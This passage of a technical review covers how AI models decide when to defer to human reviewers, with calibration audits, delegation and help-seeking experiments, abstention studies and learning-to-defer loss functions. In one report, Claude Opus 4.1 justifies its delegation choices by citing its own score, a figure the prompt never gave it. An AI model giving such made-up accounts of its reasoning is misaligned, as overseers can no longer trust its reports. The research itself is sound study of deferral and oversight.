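1. The model and at least two groups of reviewers judge the same cases, with the same information and without seeing one another's answers. The reviewers work at their normal pace.
2. In one conversation, the model estimates its chance of being right on a case. In a fresh one, it estimates the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer would be right. The auditor does the subtraction.
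3. The auditor sorts the cases into at least three bands of difficulty, using data that play no part in scoring either party.
4. In each band, the auditor calculates overplacement as the model's estimated lead over the reviewers minus its true lead.

Separate estimates matter because people generally make larger placement errors when researchers ask them directly whether they are better than others. With a single question, researchers also couldn't tell which of the two estimates was wrong. In the example, the fourth step gives +5.7 points on the easy posts, −5.5 on the middling ones and −15.5 on the hard ones.

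A test of whether a model overplaces itself has to account for how much better than the reviewers it actually is. Many studies of people count anyone who predicts a rank above 50% as overplacing themselves. *Overconfidence is universal?*, which tested people in four populations, calculated placement against both 50% and actual performance, and warns that the first measure is misleading. That measure would count a model that ranks itself above 90% of reviewers as overplacing itself, even if it does outperform 90% of them.

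#### Defining difficulty

The model's own ratings are unsuitable as the measure of difficulty because Akimitsu found that they barely track success except on the hardest problems. Educational level is also unreliable, since Claude 3 Sonnet got 44% of the high-school physics questions right and 51% of the college ones in tests by Xu and colleagues.

*KCSAT-ML* (2026) measures difficulty by the error rates of a nationwide group of exam candidates. Signals taken from models, such as the length of their output, predicted the models' accuracy better. But the paper argues that a scale based on what is hard for models would make it impossible to test whether models fail where people fail.

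Using human error rates to measure difficulty biases a test of ranking, because people will look weak on any band of questions chosen for being hard for people. An auditor could check for this by sorting the same cases on a second scale. *Confidence Comes from Experience* measures a question's difficulty by how many of three other models solved it. If the model underplaces itself on hard cases on only one of the two scales, the choice of scale probably explains some of the result. The LifeEval questions avoid the problem because the margin of error in the question sets the difficulty, and both people and models could answer them.

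#### Regression and ceiling effects

The auditor is testing for regression towards a general expectation, so they should remove only the regression created by sorting the posts. Suppose a reviewer has an 80% chance of judging any given post correctly, and the auditor labels the posts this reviewer got wrong as "hard". The reviewer then scores 0% on the hard posts, and a model that correctly estimates 80% seems to overestimate the reviewer by 80 percentage points. A second reviewer of the same ability would still get 80% of those posts right. The test therefore needs one group of reviewers to set the difficulty bands and another to supply the scores.

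Even with separate groups, a model's ranking can look wrong in the difficulty bands when the model is perfectly calibrated. *Relation between Belief and Performance in Perceptual Decision Making* explains that a decision maker's belief and performance need to match only when the experimenter groups the results by something they both know, so a perfectly calibrated model can still show a hard-easy effect. The auditor should therefore also group cases by the lead that the model estimates, and check, for example, whether the reviewer is 5 points ahead on average in the cases where the model estimates a 5-point lead for the reviewer.

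If so, the errors in the difficulty bands come from missing information, and deferring on these estimates does no harm on average when the estimated lead exceeds 1/R. Better records or inputs might still improve the estimates. In the example, the answer is no, because the reviewer is 10 points behind on the posts where the model puts the reviewer 5.5 points ahead. A simple correction to the estimates would therefore improve the decisions.

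Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so an estimate for a reviewer who is right 99% of the time can be at most 1 point too high, but it can be far too low. Random noise therefore lowers the average estimate, and lowers it more for the party whose accuracy is closer to 100%. On the easy posts, that is the reviewer, so noise alone would make the model seem to overplace itself. Choosing an easy band in which both parties are right about 90% of the time reduces this bias.

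The auditor can also simulate how much misplacement the 100% cap on estimates still causes. The simulation starts with both parties' true accuracies, adds as much random variation as the model's estimates show when the auditor repeats a question, and caps the results at 100%. Any misplacement it produces comes from the cap, not the model's judgement.

Each band also needs many cases. Suppose the model is right on 60% of hard cases and the reviewers on 50%, with independent errors and one human judgement per case. Measuring the 10-point lead to within 10 points takes about 190 cases, and measuring it to within 5 points takes about 750. Having several reviewers judge each case reduces these numbers.

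#### Reading the result

The pattern of errors across the difficulty bands helps identify their cause. A model that simply favours itself should rank itself too high at every level of difficulty. Moore and Healy's account predicts that the model will rank itself too high on easy cases and too low on hard ones, and that these errors will shrink as it learns more about the reviewers. In their experiment, participants who were least sure of other people's scores misplaced themselves most. An auditor can test this by repeating the second step with the reviewers' record in each band added to the prompt. If the errors hardly change, ignorance of the reviewers is probably not the main cause.

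A first test could use existing data. *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025) describes a study by Jansen and colleagues in which about 3,000 people in the United States answered 20 multiple-choice questions on grammar and logic and predicted how they would rank against one another. A model could answer the same questions and estimate its own accuracy and the participants' on each. Answers from half of the participants would set the difficulty of each question, and answers from the other half would supply the human scores. Twenty questions are too few for a firm conclusion about any one model, and the participants were not trained reviewers, but testing many models would show whether they tend to share the human pattern.

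## Checking whether the model's choices follow its assessments

A model can estimate both its own accuracy and the human's well and still make poor choices about when to defer. Under the comparative rule, a model defers when m is below h − 1/R, so it should defer more often when its own confidence falls, when the human's accuracy rises, or when the harm of an error grows relative to the burden of a review. Researchers have varied all three factors, and models respond much more to some than to others.

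### The Delegate Game

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested whether models act on their confidence without asking them to report it. The test, called the Delegate Game, has three steps:

1. The model answers every question alone. This baseline shows which questions it gets right and, for some models, how it spreads probability over the options.
2. A new prompt lists 50 questions. For each one, the model sees its own baseline answer, without learning whether it was right, and sees whether a teammate got the question right. The teammate is simulated, so Ackerman can set its accuracy.
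3. For each of a new set of questions, the model either answers or delegates to the teammate. Its goal is to maximise the number of questions the team gets right.

A model that acts on its confidence should delegate the questions it got wrong or was unsure of in the baseline. But a model that delegates whatever looks hard could show the same pattern. Ackerman therefore recorded surface cues such as each question's subject, its length, its share of non-alphabetic characters and, for science questions, how difficult people rated it. Where token probabilities were available, he also had the model guess what share of college-educated people would answer correctly. He then calculated a *partial correlation*, which measures how closely delegation tracks the baseline results after controlling for these cues. A value of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect one.

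Across 17 models and four question sets, the highest partial correlation between delegation and baseline correctness was 0.3. A model whose confidence predicts its accuracy poorly will score badly on this measure, even if it always acts on that confidence. Ackerman also compared delegation with the model's uncertainty in the baseline, measured by how evenly it spread probability over the options. The best model reached nearly 0.5. Newer models generally did better on both measures. The relation was weaker but still present when models had to decide whether to delegate before giving any answer.

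Surface cues often predicted delegation as well as confidence did. Yet nearly 30% of the cues that predicted delegation marked questions on which the model was more accurate. Several models, for instance, delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on those. *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, an interim report on the game, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept delegating questions whose answer was a person, although its accuracy on them was about average.

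Almost all the models delegated more to a more accurate teammate, so they made some use of the 50 results. Some still rarely delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record. OpenAI's models nearly always leaned towards answering, while xAI's Grok 3 leaned towards delegating. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its choices by comparing the teammate's score with a score for itself that the prompt did not contain. It gave its own score as 22% in one reply, where it delegated, and as 64% in another, where it answered.

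Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a team more accurate than both of its members, by 5.4 points on one question set and 8.6 on another. In most cases, the team would have done better if its more accurate member had answered everything. Adding a record of the model's own results to the prompt may help. In the interim report's experiments, this improved models' choices about which factual questions to delegate. Their explanations suggested that they relied on the record rather than any internal sense of what they knew, but that matters less to a builder than the improvement.

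### When asking costs points

Delegating carries no penalty in Ackerman's game, but models could lose points for it in an experiment by You et al. Seven open-weight models were given 2,291 multiple-choice questions, and on each one a model could answer or consult an expert. A correct answer earned one point whether it came from the model or the expert, and a wrong answer earned nothing. The prompt stated the expert's accuracy (60%, 80% or 95%), a fixed penalty of up to 0.2 points for consulting and a waiting penalty of up to 1.5 points. Every model saw every question under all 54 combinations of these terms.

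You et al. measured each model's confidence with a separate prompt that did not mention an expert, and calibrated it on other questions. Their baseline is the comparative rule with one point deducted for an error, so a model should consult when its confidence is below the expert's accuracy minus the total points deducted for consulting. A total deduction of 0.1 points corresponds to R = 10. A deduction of 1.5 points corresponds to an R of about 0.67, where consulting loses more points than the error it might prevent.

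At that highest waiting penalty, the model scores −0.5 points or less even when the expert answers correctly, and 0 when it answers wrongly itself. Asking therefore always scores worse than answering, whatever the model believes about itself or the expert. The seven models still asked on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials, and six of them asked more often than when there was no penalty for waiting.

Smaller changes in the terms had little effect, or the wrong one:

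| Change in the terms | Change in asking under the rule | Actual change in asking |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting cost rises from 0 to 0.1 points | −15.6 to −10.1 percentage points | −0.6 to +14.4 percentage points |
| Expert's accuracy rises from 60% to 95%, with free help | +42.0 to +72.4 percentage points | −4.3 to +5.6 percentage points |

A price can make models ask the expert more often, perhaps partly because any extra text about the expert draws attention to the option. When no points were at stake, adding that the expert would reply after 0 seconds raised the rate of asking in five of the seven models, by as much as 23 percentage points.

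Confidence affected the choice to ask. With no penalty for waiting, the models asked on 38.3–97.9% of the questions in their least confident tenth and on 0–52.0% of those in their most confident tenth. But a model could still ask far too often when it was most confident. With a penalty of 0.1 points for waiting, Qwen3-32B asked on 83.9% of the questions in its most confident tenth. Under the rule, no model would have asked on more than 4.9% of the questions in that tenth.

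You and colleagues also ran a shorter version on 46 models from nine developers, including some available only through an API. The expert was described as 80% accurate. At the highest waiting cost, 28 models asked more than 5% of the time and 16 of them asked more than half the time, even at the lower end of the margin of error. The other 18 did not clearly exceed 5%, so the failure is common, but a builder can't assume that a given model has it.

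#### Where the calculation fails

The models could read the numbers, and most of their difficulty lay in combining them. In tests without quiz questions, all seven picked the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time and identified the stated cost at least 97.4% of the time. When they had to choose between answering and consulting from two accuracies and a cost, they picked the better action only 58.5–69.0% of the time, where always choosing the same action would have scored 50%. When they were given both expected scores, they picked the better action 83.4–99.7% of the time.

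Putting the arithmetic in the prompt did not solve the problem, however. When the quiz prompt included the expected score from consulting, all seven models still asked more often after the first increase in the penalty for consulting, by 0.7 to 12.0 percentage points. In a test of three models on science questions, a table with both expected scores also lowered the accuracy of their own answers by 5.6 to 35.6 percentage points. Unrelated text of the same length lowered accuracy much less.

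### Fine-tuning and an external rule

You et al. then fine-tuned three of the small models to make the choice the rule favours, using three training methods. They measured *regret*, the expected points a model loses per question by not taking the better action. On new questions with terms in the training range, regret fell by 59% to 87%, from 0.100–0.129 points to 0.016–0.041.

As a side effect, training made the models less consistent across offers of equal value. For example, a model should treat a 90% accurate expert with a 0.1-point fee the same as an 80% accurate expert with no fee. You et al. grouped offers of equal value in threes. The models treated the three differently in 5–10% of groups before training and in 11–31% afterwards. Part of this increase may be unavoidable, because a model that ignores the terms will treat equal offers alike even if its choices are wrong. In a control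 run, Qwen3-4B was trained on prompts whose stated terms did not match the choices it was taught, and it was inconsistent in fewer than 1% of groups.

Regret in the same control fell by 56%, compared with 80% in the matching run with correct terms, so much of the improvement from training probably came from a general change in how often the model asked. Training also didn't carry over reliably to waiting costs above the training range, where regret fell in two of the models and rose in the third, SmolLM3-3B.

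An external rule requires no training. In another experiment, eight small models could answer 2,000 trivia questions themselves or request answers from Qwen3-32B, which had been right on 64% of earlier questions. You et al. stored both sets of answers and used a simple calculation to choose between them, based on the model's calibrated confidence, the 64% figure and the cost. This earned 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the models' own choices. The answers were the same either way, so the whole gain came from choosing the source better.

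A simpler version of the rule did equally well, gaining 0.185 to 0.276 points. It replaced confidence on each question with the model's average accuracy on earlier questions, so it made the same choice for every question under a given set of terms. The models' own choices evidently lost points mostly because they mishandled costs and average accuracies, which are the easiest parts to fix. Case-by-case estimates may still be useful, because the models rated their confidence on a coarse scale from 0 to 9, one of them gave no useful variation, and the rule assumed that the expert was equally accurate on every question.

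### Evidence that confidence drives the choice

Confidence and asking could be linked only because both depend on something else, such as how hard a question looks. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this with abstention in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. Four models, including GPT-4o, first answered 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions without being able to abstain, then saw the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option.

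GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its first-round confidence, taken from token probabilities and calibrated, predicted whether it would abstain far better than the question's difficulty, the question's wording or the availability of relevant information. Its chance of abstaining fell by about 12 percentage points for every 10-point rise in confidence, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

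Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence has a causal effect on abstention by altering the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the difference between its activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference as the model read 500 questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when pushed most strongly towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when pushed most strongly towards high confidence.

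Kumaran and colleagues' result is good evidence that something inside the model controls whether it abstains, but this may not be confidence alone. They sorted the questions by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining. Adding the resulting pattern therefore reduces abstention partly by acting on it directly, rather than through confidence. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but they measure that shift with the same gap, which almost determines whether the model abstains.

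In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and stated their confidence before learning that they would later choose between sending the answer to a user and saying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. Token probabilities did not reliably predict one better than the other. In Gemma 4, adding a pattern linked to stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained.

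A stated confidence of 90% may partly reflect a system's readiness to stand by its answer. An auditor who finds that the system's choices follow its stated confidence still has to check whether that confidence tracks accuracy.

### Changing the penalty for mistakes

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty for wrong answers, which none of the abstention tests described above did. Its test, RiskEval, used the kind of scoring that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes, with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points. Under this scoring, answering is worthwhile only when confidence is at least about 9% at a penalty of 0.1, 91% at 10 and 99% at 100. The prompt stated the penalty but not the confidence threshold.

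Ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, hardly reacted to the penalty. They almost never abstained, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where they made many mistakes, and their stated confidence stayed the same. Their confidence should have stayed the same, since a penalty doesn't change whether an answer is right, but their decisions about when to abstain should have changed. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference.

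Wang et al. also applied the threshold externally, using each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved every model's score. But all ten scores remained below zero, so a system that abstained on every question would have done better. The models' stated confidence was too high. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, averaged 91% and was rarely right. Builders should calibrate a model's confidence before applying an external rule, as You et al. did.

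### A threshold that barely moves

These results are consistent with each other if a model asks or abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold that barely changes with the circumstances. For example, a moderation model might ask for a review whenever it is less than 70% confident.

| Reviewer's accuracy | R | Should ask below | Asks below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 90% | 70% |
| 75% | 20 | 70% | 70% |
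| 60% | 20 | 55% | 70% |
| 95% | 2 | 45% | 70% |

In every row, this model asks more when it is less confident, and raising its confidence artificially would make it ask less. An experiment like that of Kumaran and colleagues would therefore show that confidence drives its behaviour, but changing the penalty or the reviewer's accuracy would have no effect. The model's choices match the rule only in the second row, by luck. A fixed threshold can also look rational when the stakes never change. This may help explain why Barkan and colleagues found choices that were roughly rational given inflated forecasts, since their contracts always paid or cost a dollar.

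Real thresholds are less rigid than this one. When Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to seek an oracle's advice if its confidence was below a stated percentage, changing the percentage affected its choices about as strongly as its own confidence did. GPT-4o was too cautious. With a stated threshold of only 46%, it was as likely to ask as to answer even when it was 80% confident. The same instruction barely affected Gemma 3 27B until the researchers found a paraphrase that worked. Still, models seem to adjust more readily to a threshold they are given than to a cost from which they have to derive one.

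The reviewer's accuracy also affects models' choices more in some settings than others. Models in the Delegate Game responded to a teammate's 50 results, while those tested by You and colleagues largely ignored accuracy stated as a percentage. The difference may come from the format or from the models, which were mostly much larger in the Delegate Game. Neither study tested both formats on the same models.

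The evidence has other gaps. All these experiments used quiz questions with a single right answer, which are simpler than a moderation queue or a long software task. The seven models in the main help-seeking experiment had at most 32 billion parameters and ran with reasoning turned off. You et al. chose them partly because they asked for free help neither almost always nor almost never. The expert in that experiment was only described to the models, so they never saw answers that might have shown them how useful its help was. The trivia experiment used a real expert model, and the models tested still responded only slightly to cost, but they were also small.

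Stronger models may well do better, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Chu and Huang's scenarios. But those scenarios gave every probability, whereas a deployed system has to estimate m itself.

### Testing a system's choices

An auditor can test a particular system on a few hundred past cases. The system's confidence should come from a separate prompt that doesn't offer the option of asking, because Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence measured alongside such an option already reflects the decision. The auditor then changes one term at a time, with the cases and the rest of the prompt held fixed:

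- The reviewer's accuracy, given once as a percentage and once as a list of past results, as in the label-swap test.
- The cost ratio, including one value below 1, at which any request is a mistake whatever the system's estimates are.
- The wording, with the accuracy and costs unchanged. The choices should not change either.

For the first two changes, the auditor can calculate how much the rate of asking should change. Suppose R is 20 and the reviewer's stated accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, so the threshold should rise from 65% to 85%. If the system's calibrated confidence lies between those thresholds on 120 of 400 cases, the rate of asking should rise by 30 percentage points. If it rises by only 6, the system has made a fifth of the right adjustment. In the main help-seeking experiment, none of the seven models made more than about 11% of the adjustment warranted by the expert's accuracy.

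## Learning when to defer from records of human decisions

Developers who can't rely on a model to compare its own accuracy with a human reviewer's can train a system to make the comparison. This approach, called *learning to defer*, trains a classifier to answer cases and a rejector to decide whether each case goes to the classifier or to a human. Each training record contains the case, the correct answer and the human's answer.

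The correct answer has to come from someone other than the human in the record. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) suggest that, for chest X-rays, the consensus of at least three radiologists could serve as the correct answer and another radiologist's reading as the human's answer. The records don't need to contain everything the human knew. If a radiologist reads some kinds of scan better because she has the patient's history, her higher accuracy on those scans will show up in the records even though the classifier never sees the history.

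The simplest method trains a classifier to predict the correct answer and a second model to predict whether the human will be right, then defers whenever the human's predicted chance of being right is higher than the classifier's. Raghu and colleagues divided retinal photographs between doctors and an algorithm in a similar way. But the classifier is trained as if it had to answer every case, so some of that training may be wasted on cases that the human will take anyway. Training both models together avoids this, but it requires a suitable loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize.

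### Why training needs a substitute loss

The loss that matters is the number of mistakes the whole system makes, which includes both the cases the classifier keeps and gets wrong and the cases that go to a human who gets them wrong. A neural network learns by calculating how a tiny change in each of its weights would change the loss, then adjusting the weights to lower it. This doesn't work with a count of mistakes, because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no decisions, so the count stays the same.

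Finding the best pair by other means is also hard. Mozannar and colleagues study classifiers and rejectors that each divide the data with a single straight boundary. They prove that, even when some such pair makes no mistakes, no efficient algorithm can reliably find a pair with an error rate noticeably below 50% unless the problem classes NP and RP are the same, which most computer scientists doubt. Without deferral, a standard method quickly finds an error-free straight boundary if one exists.

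Builders therefore minimise a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that stands in for the count of mistakes. A surrogate is *consistent* if the classifier and rejector that minimise it also minimise the system's true error. This guarantee assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any rule.

### Deferring as an extra class

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more answer that the classifier can give. A network that sorts posts into three categories gets a fourth output, and the four outputs are positive numbers that add up to 1. The system gives whichever answer has the highest output, and defers if that answer is "defer". The loss on each training case is

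−log(output for the correct answer) − log(output for "defer"), if the human was right

−log(output for the correct answer), if the human was wrong

The second line is the ordinary loss for training a classifier. When the human was right, training also pushes up the output for "defer".

Suppose the model's best answer to some kind of post has a probability of 0.6 of being correct, and the human is right with probability 0.8. Over 100 such posts, training pushes up the best answer 60 times, the other answers 40 times between them and "defer" 80 times, which makes 180 pushes. The average loss is lowest when each output equals its share of the pushes:

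| Output | Pushes | Ideal output |
|---|---|---|
| Best answer | 60 | 60/180 = 0.33 |
| Other answers | 40 | 40/180 = 0.22 |
| Defer | 80 | 80/180 = 0.44 |

"Defer" has the highest output, so the post goes to the human. In general, if the model's best answer has chance m of being right and the human has chance h, the ideal outputs are m/(1 + h) for that answer and h/(1 + h) for "defer". The denominators are the same, so "defer" has the higher output when h is greater than m, as in the comparative rule when reviews are free. Mozannar and Sontag also give a more general loss in which each option can have any cost. If deferring has an extra cost of 1/R, the ideal outputs under this loss follow the full rule.

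#### Recovering the human's accuracy

A builder often needs h itself, for instance to audit the estimate or to apply a new value of R without retraining. If d is the output for "defer", then d = h/(1 + h), which rearranges to

h = d/(1 − d)

In the example, d is 0.444, and 0.444/0.556 gives back 0.8. Dividing the best answer's 0.333 by the same 0.556 gives back its 0.6.

The formula estimates the human's accuracy well only if the network's outputs are close to ideal. The ideal deferral output d never exceeds 0.5, because the human's accuracy h never exceeds 1, but nothing in the network enforces that limit. For a human who is right 95% of the time, the ideal output is 0.487. If the network's output is just 0.02 too high, at 0.507, the formula puts the human's accuracy at 103%. The decision to defer may still be correct, because it depends only on which output is highest. But an accuracy of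 103% is impossible, and for a less accurate human, a slightly high output gives a wrong estimate that looks plausible.

The *one-versus-all* loss, which Verma and Nalisnick proposed in 2022, fixes this by separating the outputs. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) describes it alongside alternative losses. Each output corresponds to a separate yes-or-no question, and the outputs no longer have to add up to 1. For "defer", the question is whether the human will be right. Training pushes that output towards 1 when the human was right and towards 0 when the human was wrong, so its ideal value is h. In the example, the ideal outputs are 0.6 for the best answer and 0.8 for "defer". This loss is also consistent, and its estimate of h can't exceed 1. The estimate can still be wrong, so the auditor has to check its calibration,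 as with any other estimate.

### When the model is too simple for the guarantee

Consistency assumes a model that can represent any rule, but builders often use small models because records of human decisions are expensive and small models need fewer of them. A small model that can't answer every case well may still be able to answer the cases the human can't. A surrogate loss is *realizable-consistent* if minimising it finds a model and deferral rule that, together with the human, make no mistakes, whenever such a pair of the chosen type exists.

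Mozannar and colleagues show that the extra-class and one-versus-all losses lack this property. For example, suppose the human gets a case right, and the network gives "defer" 0.9 and the correct answer 0.1. The system makes no mistake, but the extra-class loss is 2.41, mostly because the output for the correct answer is low. The lowest possible loss on such a case is still 1.39, when both outputs are 0.5. Training therefore keeps adjusting the classifier to do better on cases it will never have to answer.

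Their alternative, RealizableSurrogate, adds the two outputs together before taking the logarithm:

−2 log(output for the correct answer + output for "defer"), if the human was right

−2 log(output for the correct answer), if the human was wrong

In the same case, the outputs add up to 1 and the loss is 0, so either way of getting the case right is enough. Mozannar and colleagues could not establish whether this loss was also consistent in the ordinary sense. Mao and colleagues (2024) proved that it is, as long as deferring is penalized only for the human's mistakes. For other penalties, such as the price of a review, they replace the logarithm with a simpler function and prove that the new loss has both kinds of consistency.

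The practical difference is large on data designed to show it and small on other data. The table gives the percentage of cases the whole system got right in tests by Mozannar and colleagues. In the image test with a simulated human, the human is always right on five of the ten kinds of image and guesses on the rest.

| Task | Realizable-Surrogate | Extra class | One-versus-all | Two predictors compared | Model's confidence only |
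|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data with a perfect solution | 97.9 | 89.1 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 88.2 |
| Images, simulated human | 79.5 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 62.1 | 74.7 |
| Hate speech | 92.4 | 91.3 | 91.9 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| Very noisy photographs | 75.5 | 70.7 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 75.6 |
| Chest X-rays (airspace opacity) | 91.3 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 90.5 | 89.9 |

Selective prediction, in the last column, ignores the human's strengths. It had the highest score on four of the nine tasks with real human answers, including hate speech and the noisiest photographs. Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying the comparison of two predictors first and say it outperforms selective prediction, but it did so on only three of these nine tasks. This may be because the human's accuracy in these datasets varied little, or varied in ways a model could not predict from the features. Mao and colleagues (2024) compared six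 losses on three of the same datasets, and the best and worst differed by less than a percentage point on each. A builder should therefore test whether human accuracy is predictable before choosing between losses. If a model trained to predict the human's mistakes does no better than always predicting the human's average error rate, there is little for the more elaborate methods to learn.

### Training the model where people are weak

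Joint training can produce a classifier that is less accurate on its own but more useful alongside human reviewers. For example, a platform might receive 600 posts in dialect A, which its reviewers always judge correctly, and 400 in dialect B, which they judge correctly 60% of the time. A small model trained on all the posts classifies 80% of each dialect correctly. If it is trained to concentrate on dialect B instead, it classifies 95% of B correctly but only 50% of A. If the reviewers handle dialect A in both cases, the combined system gets 600 + 320 = 920 posts right with the general model and 600 + 380 = 980 with the specialised one.

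Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, calculate how much accuracy a builder can lose by training the classifier first and the rejector afterwards, instead of training them together. They measure a model type's flexibility by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that it can label in every possible way. If the classifier's VC dimension is D, some combination of data and human gives separate training an error rate at least 1/(D + 1) higher than joint training. That is 10 percentage points when D is 9 and 0.1 when D is 999. They also prove that, for the best-chosen model types, the gap is at most the rejector's VC dimension divided by the classifier's. So the worst-case benefit of joint training shrinks as the classifier grows more flexible relative to the rejector, and a builder with a large network may lose little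 by training the parts separately. Such a system may still need to defer, because a human may have information that the classifier lacks.

Specialisation also lowers accuracy when no human is available. If every reviewer in the example is away for a day, the general model gets 800 posts right and the specialised one only 680. Mozannar and colleagues note that a classifier trained this way can have high error on the cases it defers. They propose adding an adjustable term to the loss so that the classifier learns those cases too. An operator who expects to run without reviewers, even briefly, should first measure the classifier's accuracy on the deferred cases.

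Better overall performance also does not guarantee fair treatment of each group. Mozannar and Sontag tested deferral on tweets with a simulated human who was equally accurate on African-American English and other tweets. The classifier alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, by 22.6 percentage points. The simulated human's gap was 3 points. Deferring by comparing two predictors produced a gap of 44.9 points, and Mozannar and Sontag's own loss function did not do significantly better. Testing the classifier and the simulated human separately would not have revealed this larger gap.

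### Several experts

A platform usually has more than one reviewer, and some specialise. In *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) give the model a separate output for each expert. The loss adds a term for each expert, weighted by 1 minus the cost of deferring to that expert. This cost can include a fee as well as the expert's mistakes.

Suppose the model's best answer is right with probability 0.6, reviewer A with probability 0.8 and reviewer B with probability 0.9, and both reviewers are free. The ideal outputs are these probabilities divided by 2.7 (1 + 0.8 + 0.9), which gives 0.22 for the model's answer, 0.30 for A and 0.33 for B. The post goes to B because B's output is the highest.

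As experts are added, the same differences in accuracy produce smaller differences in output. With ten reviewers who are each right 90% of the time, every reviewer's ideal output is 0.09 and the best answer's is 0.06. The guarantee on the system's error also weakens. Mao and colleagues (2023) prove limits on how far this error can exceed the best achievable error when training stops slightly above the surrogate's minimum. For the logarithmic loss, the limit is proportional to the number of experts plus one. If training stops 0.0001 above the minimum, the excess error is at most 2.8 percentage points with one expert and 15.6 with ten. These are worst cases, but they are a reason to have reviewers with similar skills share one output, which also pools their records.

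### Cascades from a small model to a large one to a human

The methods so far suit tasks with a fixed list of answers. Systems built on language models more often use a *cascade*, in which a cheap model tries first, a more expensive model takes what the first can't handle, and a human takes what remains. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, built one from two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters:

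1. The small model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. One of the two models judges whether the answer is correct. Its probabilities for "yes" and "no" give a raw confidence.
3. A formula fitted to 100 past questions turns this into a calibrated confidence, along with a measure of how uncertain that figure is.
4. If the figure is too uncertain, the question goes to the human. Otherwise the system keeps the answer if confidence is high enough, and has the large model write a new one if it isn't.
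5. The large model's answer goes through a similar check, and the human takes the question if that figure is too uncertain.

A large model needs much less computation to check an answer than to write one, so it can be worthwhile to have it check the small model's work. Fanconi and van der Schaar measured the accuracy gained per unit of computing cost, relative to simply switching from the small model to the large one. The table gives the change in that ratio, with standard errors, when the checker gave a single "yes" or "no" answer.

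| Questions | Small model checks | Large model checks |
|---|---|---|
| School science, easy | −4% ± 17 | +118% ± 16 |
| School science, hard | −5% ± 12 | +38% ± 14 |
| US medical exam (MedQA) | −14% ± 9 | +6% ± 10 |
| Indian medical exam (MedMCQA) | −5% ± 9 | −4% ± 9 |

The cascade was clearly worthwhile only on school science questions with the large model as the checker. In a second test, the system adjusted its thresholds over 1,000 questions, using the correct answers the human supplied. On three of the four question sets, the full cascade then had a lower combined cost of errors, computing and human help than either model with a human to defer to. It had no clear advantage on MedQA, which Fanconi and van der Schaar attribute to poor confidence estimates. This is discouraging because they propose the system for work such as medicine.

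The human in these tests was simulated and always gave the correct answer, and consulting it carried a tenth of the penalty for an error. The cascade therefore follows the escalation threshold at R = 10, with no term for the human's mistakes. Step 5, which decides whether to involve the human, checks only how uncertain the confidence figure is, not how high it is. If past records firmly establish that the large model is right on only 55% of some type of question, the uncertainty is low and the system could accept the answer. A builder who copies this design should instead compare the calibrated confidence with the reviewers' measured accuracy.

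### Guided deferral in clinical text

A human who receives a case usually gets no explanation of why it is difficult. In *guided deferral*, the model sends its prediction and reasons along with the case. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built such a system to read radiologists' reports on spinal scans and identify three kinds of narrowing at six levels of the spine. They took 1,800 examples from 100 reports, and about 95% were negative.

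Strong and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, after filtering out those that disagreed with the correct labels. The smaller model stated a probability for each condition and gave the main reason for and against it. A small classifier made another estimate from the model's internal activity, and the system averaged the two. On the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of flagged cases that are real, the fine-tuned model's average scored 0.94. The larger model scored 0.83 on its stated probabilities and 0.92 with the same averaging. A hospital could therefore run the smaller model on its own machines and keep patients' data private without losing accuracy on this task.

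The system defers the cases on which its probability is closest to 50%. In a pilot study, 20 researchers with biomedical backgrounds, none of them specialists in spinal disorders, judged the 30 most uncertain cases. They first decided each case alone. They saw the guidance, and could change their answer, only if they disagreed with the model. Every participant became more accurate, and on average they did better with guidance than the model did alone. They also changed their answers at different rates depending on whether the model was right, which suggests that they weren't simply following it.

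The pilot can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of learning that the model disagreed, because participants always received both. A comparison group that saw only the disagreement would settle this. Participants also got no help when they and the model made the same mistake. The system chooses cases by its own confidence, without records of human decisions, so it could defer a type of report that the hospital's doctors read less accurately than it does.

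### Handing over during a task

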